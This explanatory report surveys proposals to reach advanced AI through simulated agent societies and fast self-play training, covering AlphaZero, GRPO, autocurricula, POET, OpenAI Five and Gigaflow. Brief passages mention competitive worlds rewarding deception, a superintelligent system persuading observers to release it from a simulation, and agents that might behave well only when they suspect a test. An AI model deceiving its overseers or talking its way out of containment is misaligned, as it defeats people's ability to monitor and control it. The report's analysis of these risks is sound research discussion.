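# Simulated multi-agent societies and accelerated training as routes to advanced AI

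## What training in a simulated society involves

Training in a simulated society is one proposed route to more capable artificial intelligence. Developers put many AI agents into shared software, let them compete and cooperate for a long time, and change them according to how well they do. An *agent* here is an AI system that observes a situation, acts, and sees what its action changed. The software, called a *simulated environment*, can be as simple as a board game or as elaborate as a copy of an office program. An *agent society* is a simulated environment in which many agents interact over a long time and affect one another's situation. Much of the appeal is that a simulation can run faster than real time.

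The proposal extends the training that developers already do in simulated environments. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict large amounts of existing text, a stage called *pretraining*. The simulated training comes later and usually involves a single agent.

### One agent, then two

The method behind that practice is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things, receives a score, and is changed by a training program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a model instructed to build a table of revenue by region from raw data. The model works in an imitation of a spreadsheet program, observing the result of each action before taking the next. At the end, a grader compares the finished table with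 a reference solution and computes a score. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. A score that a rule or program computes is called a *verifiable reward*.

In single-agent training, only the model changes between attempts, so the same click on the same sheet has the same effect on the last day of training as on the first. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play* that most reinforcement learning textbooks limit themselves to this setting, with path-finding and robot planning as the standard examples.

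Adding a second agent to an environment can give the first much more to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a person alone at a board of 19 by 19 points, who has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. If another player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The value of a black move then depends on the reply, and the player replying is also learning.

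Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, agent A always plays rock and agent B mostly plays scissors. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, A scores close to +1 a round. B's training then shifts B towards paper. A keeps playing rock, but its score falls towards −1. From A's side, the environment now responds differently to the same action. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected score can change while its own behaviour and the rules of the environment stay fixed, because the other agents have updated. The mathematical guarantees that single-agent methods will settle on a good strategy then no longer apply. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses the common name for this difficulty, the "moving target problem".

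Adding a second agent makes training less stable, but it also creates new problems that no engineer had to write. The hope that agent societies will lead to advanced AI depends on these problems, and especially on the chance that they keep getting harder. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

### Self-play in AlphaZero

In *self-play*, a model trains with copies of itself, which act as opponents, partners or problem-setters. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It started with the rules of the game but no human games to study.

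The program uses a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, *v*, of how the game will end. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first. To choose a move, the program looks ahead through 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions, and that the search has not yet tried much. It then picks a move according to how often the search visited each one. The same network is used for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

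Training then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the gap between the estimated result and the real one. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities, *p*, come closer to the search's choices, π. The third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess, so the network learns to pick immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find. The updated network plays both sides of the next games, so each side faces an opponent that has improved exactly as much as it has.

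*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), which presents the final results, reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. The fully trained version, after about nine hours, played Stockfish a thousand times, winning 155 games and losing 6. During training it discovered the common human openings by itself. The same algorithm also beat the leading shogi program and an earlier DeepMind program at Go.

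AlphaZero's training method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so nothing one network learned about chess helped another play Go. AlphaZero is also a very minimal society, with two players, exact rules, automatic, error-free scoring, and a fresh board for every game.

### Three savings of time

AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, according to Silver and colleagues. Played one after another at four hours each, a plausible pace for serious human play, those games would take about 20,000 years. AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds per move and generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or roughly five years on one chip, which works out at under four seconds of chip time per game. Playing faster than people do therefore cut the time from 20,000 years to about five,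 and playing thousands of games at once cut it to nine hours.

The remaining saving comes from resetting. After a lost game, the program puts the pieces back and starts again at no cost. This matters little for chess, since anyone can set up a board, but it matters a great deal for a robot that drops a glass or an office agent that deletes the accounts. A simulation can also return to a saved point partway through and try a different continuation.

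Speeding up a simulation and running more copies in parallel both raise the total number of steps per second, but only the first shortens the time each copy takes. In the household-robot project *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), six simulators on one graphics processor produced a combined 33 steps a second. A second of simulated time took 30 steps, so the machine as a whole ran at 1.11 times real time. Each simulator alone ran at about 5.5 steps a second, less than a fifth of real time.

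The copies help more when the environment's physics is simpler to calculate. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robotics, one graphics card running 8,192 copies together reached 2.03 million steps a second on a simple exercise, balancing a pole on a cart. For pushing a soft object, it reached 8,860 steps a second, and running more than about 512 copies brought no further gain. Where the physics is simple enough, training time can fall from days to minutes, as *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes for robots' control programs.

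These savings are not equally useful for an agent society. AlphaZero could play thousands of games at once because each game was short and all of them trained one network. If agents are supposed to build on what earlier agents left behind, running a thousand copies of a society for one year does not produce a thousand years of history. Copies can pool lessons in shared weights, but only raw speed reduces the time needed to produce one long history, and a reset erases that history. The more a proposal depends on a long-lived society, the more it needs raw speed, which the household simulators could not deliver.

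### Learning from a group of attempts

AlphaZero learned from the difference between its estimate and the result. Developers of language models often use a simpler comparison, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task. A grader scores each one, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. The program then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

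With pass-or-fail scores the arithmetic is short. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The group's average is then *p*. A success stands 1 − p above it, and a failure stands p below it. To see how strong the signal is overall, square these distances, so that pluses and minuses do not cancel, and average them over the group:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

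If two of eight attempts succeed, p = 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The squares are 0.5625 for each of the two successes and 0.0625 for each of the six failures. They add up to 1.5, and dividing by eight gives 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Each success counts | Each failure counts | Average squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
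| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The training signal is strongest when half the attempts succeed. If all of them fail or all succeed, every attempt's score equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the group, however much compute the attempts used.

Standard GRPO also divides each distance by the spread of scores in the group. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the update then follows the square root of p(1 − p), which is still zero at both ends but falls off more gently on either side of one half. With two successes in eight, the update is 87 per cent of its peak size, compared with 75 per cent without the division.

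Those zeros are common in practice. If attempts are independent, a group of size *G* is all-pass or all-fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which for p = 0.25 is 32 per cent with four attempts and 10 per cent with eight. The share is higher on real tasks, because many of them are either hopeless or trivial for the model. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model on school mathematics, and 69 per cent of them were all-pass or all-fail. The model improved only from 25.5 to 28.4 per cent correct on average over seven runs, but reached 81.7 per cent with groups of eight.

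Larger groups require more attempts, so developers also try to change the pass rate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* by starting new attempts partway through earlier ones. If only one or two of eight attempts at a software repair succeeded, they reran the opening steps of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. If six or seven succeeded, they used the opening steps of a failed attempt instead. With this method, a mid-sized model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. More often, developers choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time.

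A fixed stock of tasks therefore stops giving a strong training signal as the model improves, and somebody has to make harder ones. An opponent that learns at the same rate avoids this problem, because in a game without draws an agent that meets its equal wins half the time, which is where p(1 − p) is largest. This is probably the clearest argument for self-play, but it concerns only the strength of the signal, which is just as strong in an even match that trains a useless skill.

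### Societies for training and societies for study

Many simulated societies are not used for training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists simulating human behaviour among the uses of language-model agents. A sociologist might fill an imaginary town with agents to see how a rumour spreads. The sociologist may learn more about rumours, but the model doesn't become more capable, because nobody scores the agents and no program changes their weights.

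A simulated society built for study has to resemble people, or its results mean little. One built for training doesn't need that resemblance, as long as the agents come out with skills that someone can use. For example, chess-playing agents can train by playing 44 million games in an afternoon and evening, which no human chess club could do.

The line between simulation and training can blur. An agent may keep written notes and act on them later, so that it adapts while its weights stay fixed. Developers can also train a later model on the record of an earlier run, and Barber and Denain found that laboratories already turn successful attempts into training examples. A lively simulated town is therefore evidence of progress toward more capable AI only if something the agents worked out there makes them, or a later model, better at a task.

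### Where opinion divides

Supporters of agent societies expect competition and cooperation to keep producing problems that no human designer would have thought of. Others prefer to train agents on a very large number of narrow tasks, each with a clear score. A third group wants to train agents in stages, roughly as children grow up, with much of the emphasis on the order of experience. Sceptics reply that human text, real use and ordinary scaling already provide what a simulated society is meant to provide. Experiments can at least partly settle much of this disagreement: whether interaction keeps producing new skills or reaches a plateau, whether those skills carry over to other work, and how much a sufficiently faithful simulation costs. It is also unclear whether competition will push developers to use simulated societies regardless of the results.

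## The case for societies of interacting agents

An agent that trains alone learns only what its environment requires, and somebody has to build that environment. Researchers need many varied environments, but making them is slow, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting shortage the "problem problem". They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many complex environments, so in their view the limit on a solitary agent's intelligence rises only as fast as engineers can build new environments.

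They look to natural history for a solution. Early photosynthesising organisms were the main source of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and so changed the conditions of life for everything that came after. The problem this created for later species was a by-product of how the earlier ones stayed alive, and nobody had to design it. If software agents changed each other's circumstances in the same way, they would produce their own training problems.

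### How agents set each other problems

An agent in such a society has to learn both which strategy to follow and how to carry it out using elementary moves. For example, two agents in a simulated orchard might both learn to pick apples quickly. One then discovers that it gets more apples by standing in the best corner and driving the other away. The second agent now has a reason to learn how to slip past a guard, a skill that was worthless before. If it succeeds, guarding yields fewer apples, and the first agent has to learn something new. Leibo and colleagues call each such change in which strategies work best a *challenge*, and an autocurriculum is a chain of these challenges.

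Interaction between agents helps with an old problem in reinforcement learning. Training can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has produced it, and agents rarely produce complicated behaviour by accident. Developers therefore make agents sometimes try actions that look unpromising, which lowers the score and gives little guidance about where to look. In a society, an agent that always pursues the best score it knows of still ends up in unfamiliar situations, because the other agents have changed their behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

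Cooperation can also produce challenges. In a shared fishery, each fisher gains by taking more, and the stock collapses. One fisher who holds back can't save it, so the group needs a rule and a way to enforce it. In one such simulation, some agents learned to punish those who took too much, and the group began to cooperate. But punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent would prefer that another do it, which creates a second dilemma. If a society appoints monitors, someone then has to monitor them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma generally creates another. They reject models in which this chain of dilemmas ends early, arguing that those models assume monitoring takes little effort or coordination takes none. They also list the suspicion among their open questions and ask what experiment could refute it.

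Their most important concession is that agents can keep adapting without learning anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Forgetting has the same effect in richer games, because an old strategy starts to work again once agents lose the ability to beat it. Developers deal with this by making agents play many older versions of themselves as well as the latest one.

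Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because animals also live among competitors but only humans have built up science and technology. Leibo and colleagues think the difference is humans' exceptionally long cultural memory. Crowding puts people under pressure to invent, others copy what works, the population grows, and a larger population is less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies. They don't claim to know how to build that loop in software.

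### From absorbing data to generating it

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, restate the case in terms of data. Learning systems have improved as their datasets have grown, and the largest datasets consist of what people have written and recorded. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect models to absorb this material faster than people can add to it, which would move the bottleneck from absorbing data to generating novel data.

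Their example is the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics. They say a model trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the result. The example shows that a fixed dataset has limits, but it is an awkward argument for simulated societies, because agents in a simulation could not have discovered the result either unless a programmer had already put quantum mechanics into the simulator. A simulated society can generate new strategies, skills, conventions and perhaps mathematics, but discovering new facts about nature still requires observing nature.

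A reinforcement learning agent can generate unlimited data by acting and recording what happens. In a small, unchanging world, though, it settles on a good routine and repeats it, so its data stop containing anything new. Naively training a language model on its own output can cause a related problem, as rare cases drop out and the next round of data is narrower. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues instead want what they call *compounding innovation*, in which each new behaviour creates data from which agents can learn the next. In their view, human culture works this way, but multi-agent algorithms, as of 2024, "still fail" at it.

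They then discuss social processes that might supply it, beginning with population pressure. When a behaviour succeeds, more agents take it up and each earns less from it, so agents that find a neglected resource do better. Leibo and other researchers built this into a training method called Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which successful groups grow until crowding makes their existing behaviour less rewarding and pushes them to change it. But this pressure works through competition, and agents often fail to reach arrangements that require cooperation.

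Arms races supply a different kind of novelty. Faster cheetahs favor the evolution of faster prey, which in turn favor faster cheetahs. In training, arms races keep opponents well matched, as self-play does, so even beginners get a useful training signal.

But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that arms races alone eventually stop producing new strategies. In games where two players have exactly opposed interests, the range of sensible strategies shrinks as skill rises, until only a few remain that beat one another in a cycle. The researchers conclude that innovation seems able to compound only outside such games. This is a large concession, because chess, shogi and Go, the games in which AlphaZero made self-play famous, are all of this type.

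Once agents can recognise one another, they can return favours. This gives others a reason to cheat, which gives everyone a reason to detect cheats, and so on. Some biologists think a contest like this drove the growth of primate brains. Agents that recognise one another can also copy each other. In experiments, reinforcement learning agents have learned to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, and some could do so in new surroundings and with unfamiliar experts.

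Copying spreads a discovery with little effort, but it doesn't produce new ones. If inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers do better than inventors, inventors become rare, and soon there is little worth copying. It also matters a good deal which agents interact with each other. For example, AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that rivalled champions at StarCraft II, drew its opponents from several separate pools so that it would face different strategies.

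Finally, separate units can combine into a larger one, as cells did in animals and insects did in colonies. Biologists call these changes *major evolutionary transitions*. The larger unit can shape what its parts experience, which helps when no part gains by cooperating alone but all would gain by switching together. By giving every part the same simple choice at the same moment, the larger unit can get them all to switch at once. Hierarchical training methods imitate this with a high-level controller that directs several low-level ones. The two levels are hard to train together because the high-level controller needs competent low-level controllers to direct, and they need useful direction from it.

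In biology, the parts of a larger whole tend to become simpler because simple parts are easier to control. Mitochondria, once free-living bacteria, now depend on the genes of the cell around them, and specialised insect castes have smaller brains. An AI society that followed this pattern might become more capable as a whole while its members became less so. That would suit a developer who wanted to use the whole society, but not one who hoped to extract a single clever agent.

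Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human culture as the exception. Language lets a group store far more knowledge than one brain can hold and pass it on accurately, while individuals stay versatile and move between groups. They suggest that something similar may have begun on the internet, where people and language models now read each other's writing, though it could be undermined as self-generated data becomes less varied.

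Each process, by their own account, has brought only partial success, and they propose combining the processes. Developers would engineer some parts directly, such as curiosity or a module for social learning, and let others emerge, such as the way a group aligns its members' incentives. The processes may be sufficient in combination, but nothing in the biology guarantees it. Developers could at least test whether the processes help each other by building a society with all of them, removing one at a time while holding compute (the amount of calculation) constant, and checking whether later generations still do things that earlier ones could not.

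### What evolution proves

Much of this case rests on the fact that evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced general intelligence once. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, then people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

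Chalmers names artificial evolution, in which developers vary a population of programs and keep the better ones, as one of several routes to advanced AI. It has an advantage over copying a human brain into a computer. Developers could improve an evolutionary process that had reached human level and let it continue, whereas a more accurate copy of a brain would still be only that brain. His paper doesn't rank this route first, but he seems to have favored it more strongly in a talk the year before. According to a blog report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he said that simulated evolution was "where my money is".

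Evolution shows that it is possible to produce general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including many never encountered before, but not that it is easy. The AI researcher Richard Ngo explained why in 2020. Training improves a model through small changes, each of which has to raise its score, and Ngo asked how often an environment offers a path of such changes that leads to general intelligence. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments offer such a path and that general intelligence brings a large advantage in them. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare and that training in most environments gets stuck at narrow skill.

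Ngo leaned towards hard paths, though with considerable uncertainty, partly because of the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to master chess, and later had similar hopes for other games. Chess, Go and StarCraft each needed much less of it than expected. Training rewards a model for its score on a given task, and a narrow skill is usually enough to score well.

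Humans became intelligent without anyone arranging their environment, but Ngo argued that this is weak evidence about how easily general intelligence arises, because only beings in whom it did arise can ask the question. They will find that it arose on their planet whether it arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion.

Ngo also imagined giving another species as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or using more energy, then keeping its body the same and letting its brain evolve for about a hundred million years. He expected that most species would gain useful narrow abilities but never reach advanced mathematics. Our ancestors had large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, nimble fingers, flexible voices and a need to coordinate while hunting, and nobody knows how many of these had to coincide.

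If the right environments are rare, their design deserves far more attention than it gets, and Ngo listed the presence of other learning agents among the features that might make an environment suitable. Rarity would also mean that putting many agents into a world does not guarantee success, and some of the other features, such as hands that can use any tool, are hard to simulate. Ngo accepted that developers can skip some of the steps evolution went through, for example by giving agents human text so that they need not invent language.

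The biological claims and the engineering claims therefore need different kinds of evidence. The biological claims are about the past, such as that group life enlarged primate brains or that language made culture cumulative. Biologists can compare species and study remains, but they can't rerun human evolution without language. Even if all these claims are true, they show only that social life helped in combination with everything else our ancestors had.

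Software experiments can show whether a society keeps producing behaviours that earlier generations lacked, or whether its agents learn an unfamiliar task faster than agents trained alone with the same compute. The broader claim that some society would produce general intelligence is harder to test fairly. A success would prove it, but supporters could blame any failure on a world that was too small or too simple.

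### Generating the worlds as well as the agents

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, was encouraged by the existence of human intelligence but thought that most attempts to imitate evolution had left out half of the process. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn everything that researchers now design by hand. He divides the work into three "pillars": learning the structure of the neural network, learning the learning method itself, and generating the environments. He argues mainly from the history of computer vision, where researchers first wrote the rules for recognising objects, then designed only the visual features, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole task, with better results. He expects the design of AI systems to follow the same path.

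Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least explored. Self-play without it has produced excellent players, but their world stays fixed. He writes that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. In nature, the environment grows along with its inhabitants. Trees make room for vines and canopy butterflies, which make room for other species. On this view, a society of agents in a fixed world does better than a single agent but still reaches a plateau, where further training brings no improvement.

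With several co-authors, he had already built a small system that generates its own environments, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET. It starts with an easy obstacle course and one simulated robot learning to cross it. When the robot does well enough, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller tree stump. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots, the same middle range of difficulty where groups of attempts give the strongest training signal. A copy of the robot that does best on the new course then starts learning there, while the old robots continue on the old courses.

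Robots can also move between courses later. In many cases, a robot that had learned on a different course replaced one that had settled into a poor way of moving, and went on to do much better. A designer could not easily have planned that sequence of courses. But POET could only vary hills, gaps and stumps, so, as Clune acknowledges, it could never have produced a door, a swimming world or a game of chess.

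A system that can generate any environment needs a way to choose among them, since most possible worlds would be useless for training. Clune argues that rewarding worlds directly for raising intelligence won't work, because early agents would all score zero. He suggests keeping a world if agents trained in other worlds learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. The first condition selects for *transfer* (improvement on tasks that were not part of the training) and would weed out worlds that are difficult only because they are arbitrary. He thinks that probably none of his ideas will work unchanged.

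Clune calls the programme "a bet on learning in simulated worlds". An agent could become generally intelligent without any contact with the real world, and would then learn about it quickly. That would remove the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when developers take an agent out of the simulation in which it trained. But this argument holds only if the agent is already general when it leaves the simulation. A partly successful project, whose agents did well in simulation but were slow to learn about the real world, would have produced little of use for the compute it consumed.

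In 2019 he judged, with high uncertainty, that this path was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first. He also warned that worlds built on ruthless competition might produce intelligence the fastest but might also reward deception and violence, and that some developers would use them anyway if they thought they were faster.

### Growing up under observation

A simulated world also lets developers study agents in many situations before giving them any access to the real world, which is Chalmers's main reason for recommending one. He does not think containment would last forever, because even observing the simulation lets information out, and a system far more intelligent than people could probably persuade its observers to release it. He still considers a virtual world safer than a robot body for systems near human level.

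Everything in a simulated world can run only as fast as the computer allows. Chalmers suggests giving the world a simple physics and running the agents' minds as separate programs, which avoids simulating a brain particle by particle.

Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) develops this idea into a detailed plan. A "simbox" is a simulated society in which agents are born, grow up, learn, cooperate and compete to survive, while people outside assess their capability and altruism. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model. A more complex one would resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be a lifelike fantasy world with magic in place of technology.

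The agents start out largely selfish, with a drive to gain influence over their surroundings. To get along with their neighbours, they have to learn what their neighbours want. Cannell's design would then connect that knowledge to the agents' goals, so that by adulthood the agents act in others' interests. Human judges would score the agents' conduct and keep the scores outside the simulation, so that agents could not learn to please the judges.

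In the final test, one agent has gained enough power to decide the fate of its world. It can revive all the others at the cost of its own life, or keep its power permanently and leave them dead. Cannell would also let the losers from several simulations inspect the winners' worlds and choose one to be revived in.

Judges can learn from such a test only if the agent doesn't suspect it is being tested. Cannell would therefore keep the agents ignorant of computers and simulations. He would even avoid worlds in which they might come to believe in divine judgement, since an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well. This excludes language models trained on the internet. It also limits what a simbox can produce. Cannell makes the comparison with a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE, who would most likely have become a farmer. Developers could use a simbox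 to learn which *design* for a mind turns out capable and kind, but they would then have to give that design a modern education and hope that its character survived.

Speed is also a problem. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at real-time speed or somewhat faster if they share most of their memory, but he doubts that any one agent could run much faster than that. An agent's childhood might therefore take years. He proposes placing a hundred copies of one mind in a hundred parallel worlds and pooling what they learn, so that each copy appears to its neighbours to learn almost a hundred times faster than expected.

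### Intelligence as a social product

Some supporters of the social view no longer focus mainly on sealed simulations. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. They therefore reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. In their account, primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they coordinated.

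Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the work, and merge the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. The researchers also report that reasoning models conduct something like a debate among several viewpoints in their written reasoning, though no one trained them to. If the researchers are right about all this, developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Research on human teams also offers a century of findings about group size, hierarchy and useful disagreement that AI developers have hardly used.

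The idea that a crowd of language-model agents could lead to general AI has also impressed some researchers. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* describes how neuroscientists and AI researchers mobbed Robert Yang in 2024 after he presented a simulation of 1,000 such agents in Minecraft. The agents' collective behaviour was striking, but it is not yet evidence that they had become more capable.

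Evans and colleagues again argue from biology and culture, and the history they tell has more than one possible reading. Human groups may outperform individuals partly because each person has a small memory, a short life and slow speech, and software need not share those limits. Developers can measure, task by task, whether an organised group of agents does better than one agent with the same total compute.

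Their version also loses most of the promised acceleration, because a society that includes people has to wait for them to read, decide and reply, while a sealed one can run as fast as its computers allow.

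## The case for fast training on many narrow tasks

Developers who favour narrow tasks over a lasting society want to train models on as many tasks as possible, as fast as the hardware allows. Systems that mastered one difficult domain through an enormous amount of practice made this idea more credible.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. Games last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, acted about 20,000 times per game, whereas a chess game usually takes about 80 moves.

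The system that OpenAI (2018) announced that June was playing 180 years of Dota against itself every day, on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. It played four-fifths of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones, to keep it from settling into a single strategy. A standard algorithm was enough at this scale, although the company's researchers had expected planning over such long games to require a fundamentally new one.

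*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team ran each game at about half real time because they could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. If the 2018 games ran at that speed, 180 years of play a day required about 130,000 simultaneous games, or roughly one per processor core.

By April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five had accumulated about 45,000 years of play. It beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. It had lost at a tournament the previous August, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to using eight times as much training compute.

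But the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy. When the developers tried expanding to 25 characters, the system's play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of human players but improved too slowly to be ready to face the champions. So even within one game, adding characters took a lot of extra training.

Variety during training also made the skill more robust. An early one-on-one version beat other programs but faltered against people. It began to beat people after the developers randomised the characters' health, speed and starting level.

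### Gigaflow

Researchers at Apple have tried the same approach on driving, which is closer to ordinary work than Dota is. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map. One small neural network, trained without any human driving data, controls all of them. Each agent earns a reward for reaching its own destination and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration.

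The simulator draws the size of these rewards and penalties at random for each agent. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each agent has access to its own settings but not its neighbours', so it has to learn to drive among others whose intentions it can't observe. By design, up to 5 per cent of agents are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

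A full Gigaflow training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, at less than $5 per million kilometres. The reported speed of 360,000 times real time is the total across all vehicles. Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds at once with an average of about 75 agents in each, or 2.9 million agents in total. Each agent therefore ran at roughly an eighth of real time. As with OpenAI Five, the acceleration came entirely from running many copies in parallel. This suits driving, where an episode lasts six minutes at most.

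Most driving is uneventful and teaches the network almost nothing. The training program therefore estimated how much better or worse each action had turned out than expected, and discarded the roughly 80 per cent of cases where the difference was close to zero. This more than doubled the training speed and, to the researchers' surprise, also produced a better driver.

They tested the finished network on three driving benchmarks without further training and compared it with systems that other developers had built for each benchmark. In the table, 100 is a perfect score.

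| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

CARLA is a simulated city, and Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's own, so the CARLA result is weak evidence of how the driver would handle unfamiliar roads. The other two benchmarks use maps and scenes from recorded real traffic, so they are better evidence of transfer, although the Apple researchers devised the formula for the combined Waymax score. They reviewed all 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that their driver could have avoided only five.

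Gigaflow's vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents when every agent was set to drive carefully. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gigaflow's drivers met only careful copies of themselves. The software also gave them the positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their results do not yet support claims about physical roads.

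A later attempt to build a system like Gigaflow did much worse. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained networks on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The network that did better on most measures of route completion and collisions scored 29, 17 and 23 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. This was not a strict replication, because the network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and was trained on a single processor, with 57 years of driving rather than 9,500. But the result suggests that the method is sensitive to scale and to details of the simulator. For instance, the networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration during training.

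Agents that practise only with each other may also develop habits that don't suit people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce effective but "alien" driving conventions, which they correct with a small amount of human data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the lack of sensors by using simulated camera images in self-play, and its driver could handle real-world observations after light adaptation.

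Gigaflow has some features of an agent society, since its drivers constantly get in one another's way, but nothing they do outlasts the episode. It therefore supports the specific claim that agents can gain a lot from meeting other agents even if they don't share a lasting world.

### From one domain to thousands

OpenAI Five and Gigaflow's driving network can each do only the one task they were trained on. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argue that developers can overcome this limitation by greatly increasing the number and variety of training tasks. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

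Barnett and colleagues based their 2025 argument on the history of language models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually trained a model on general text and then retrained it for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues thought reinforcement learning was still at the earlier stage, with models that trained on a few kinds of task and did badly on others. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce the same change.

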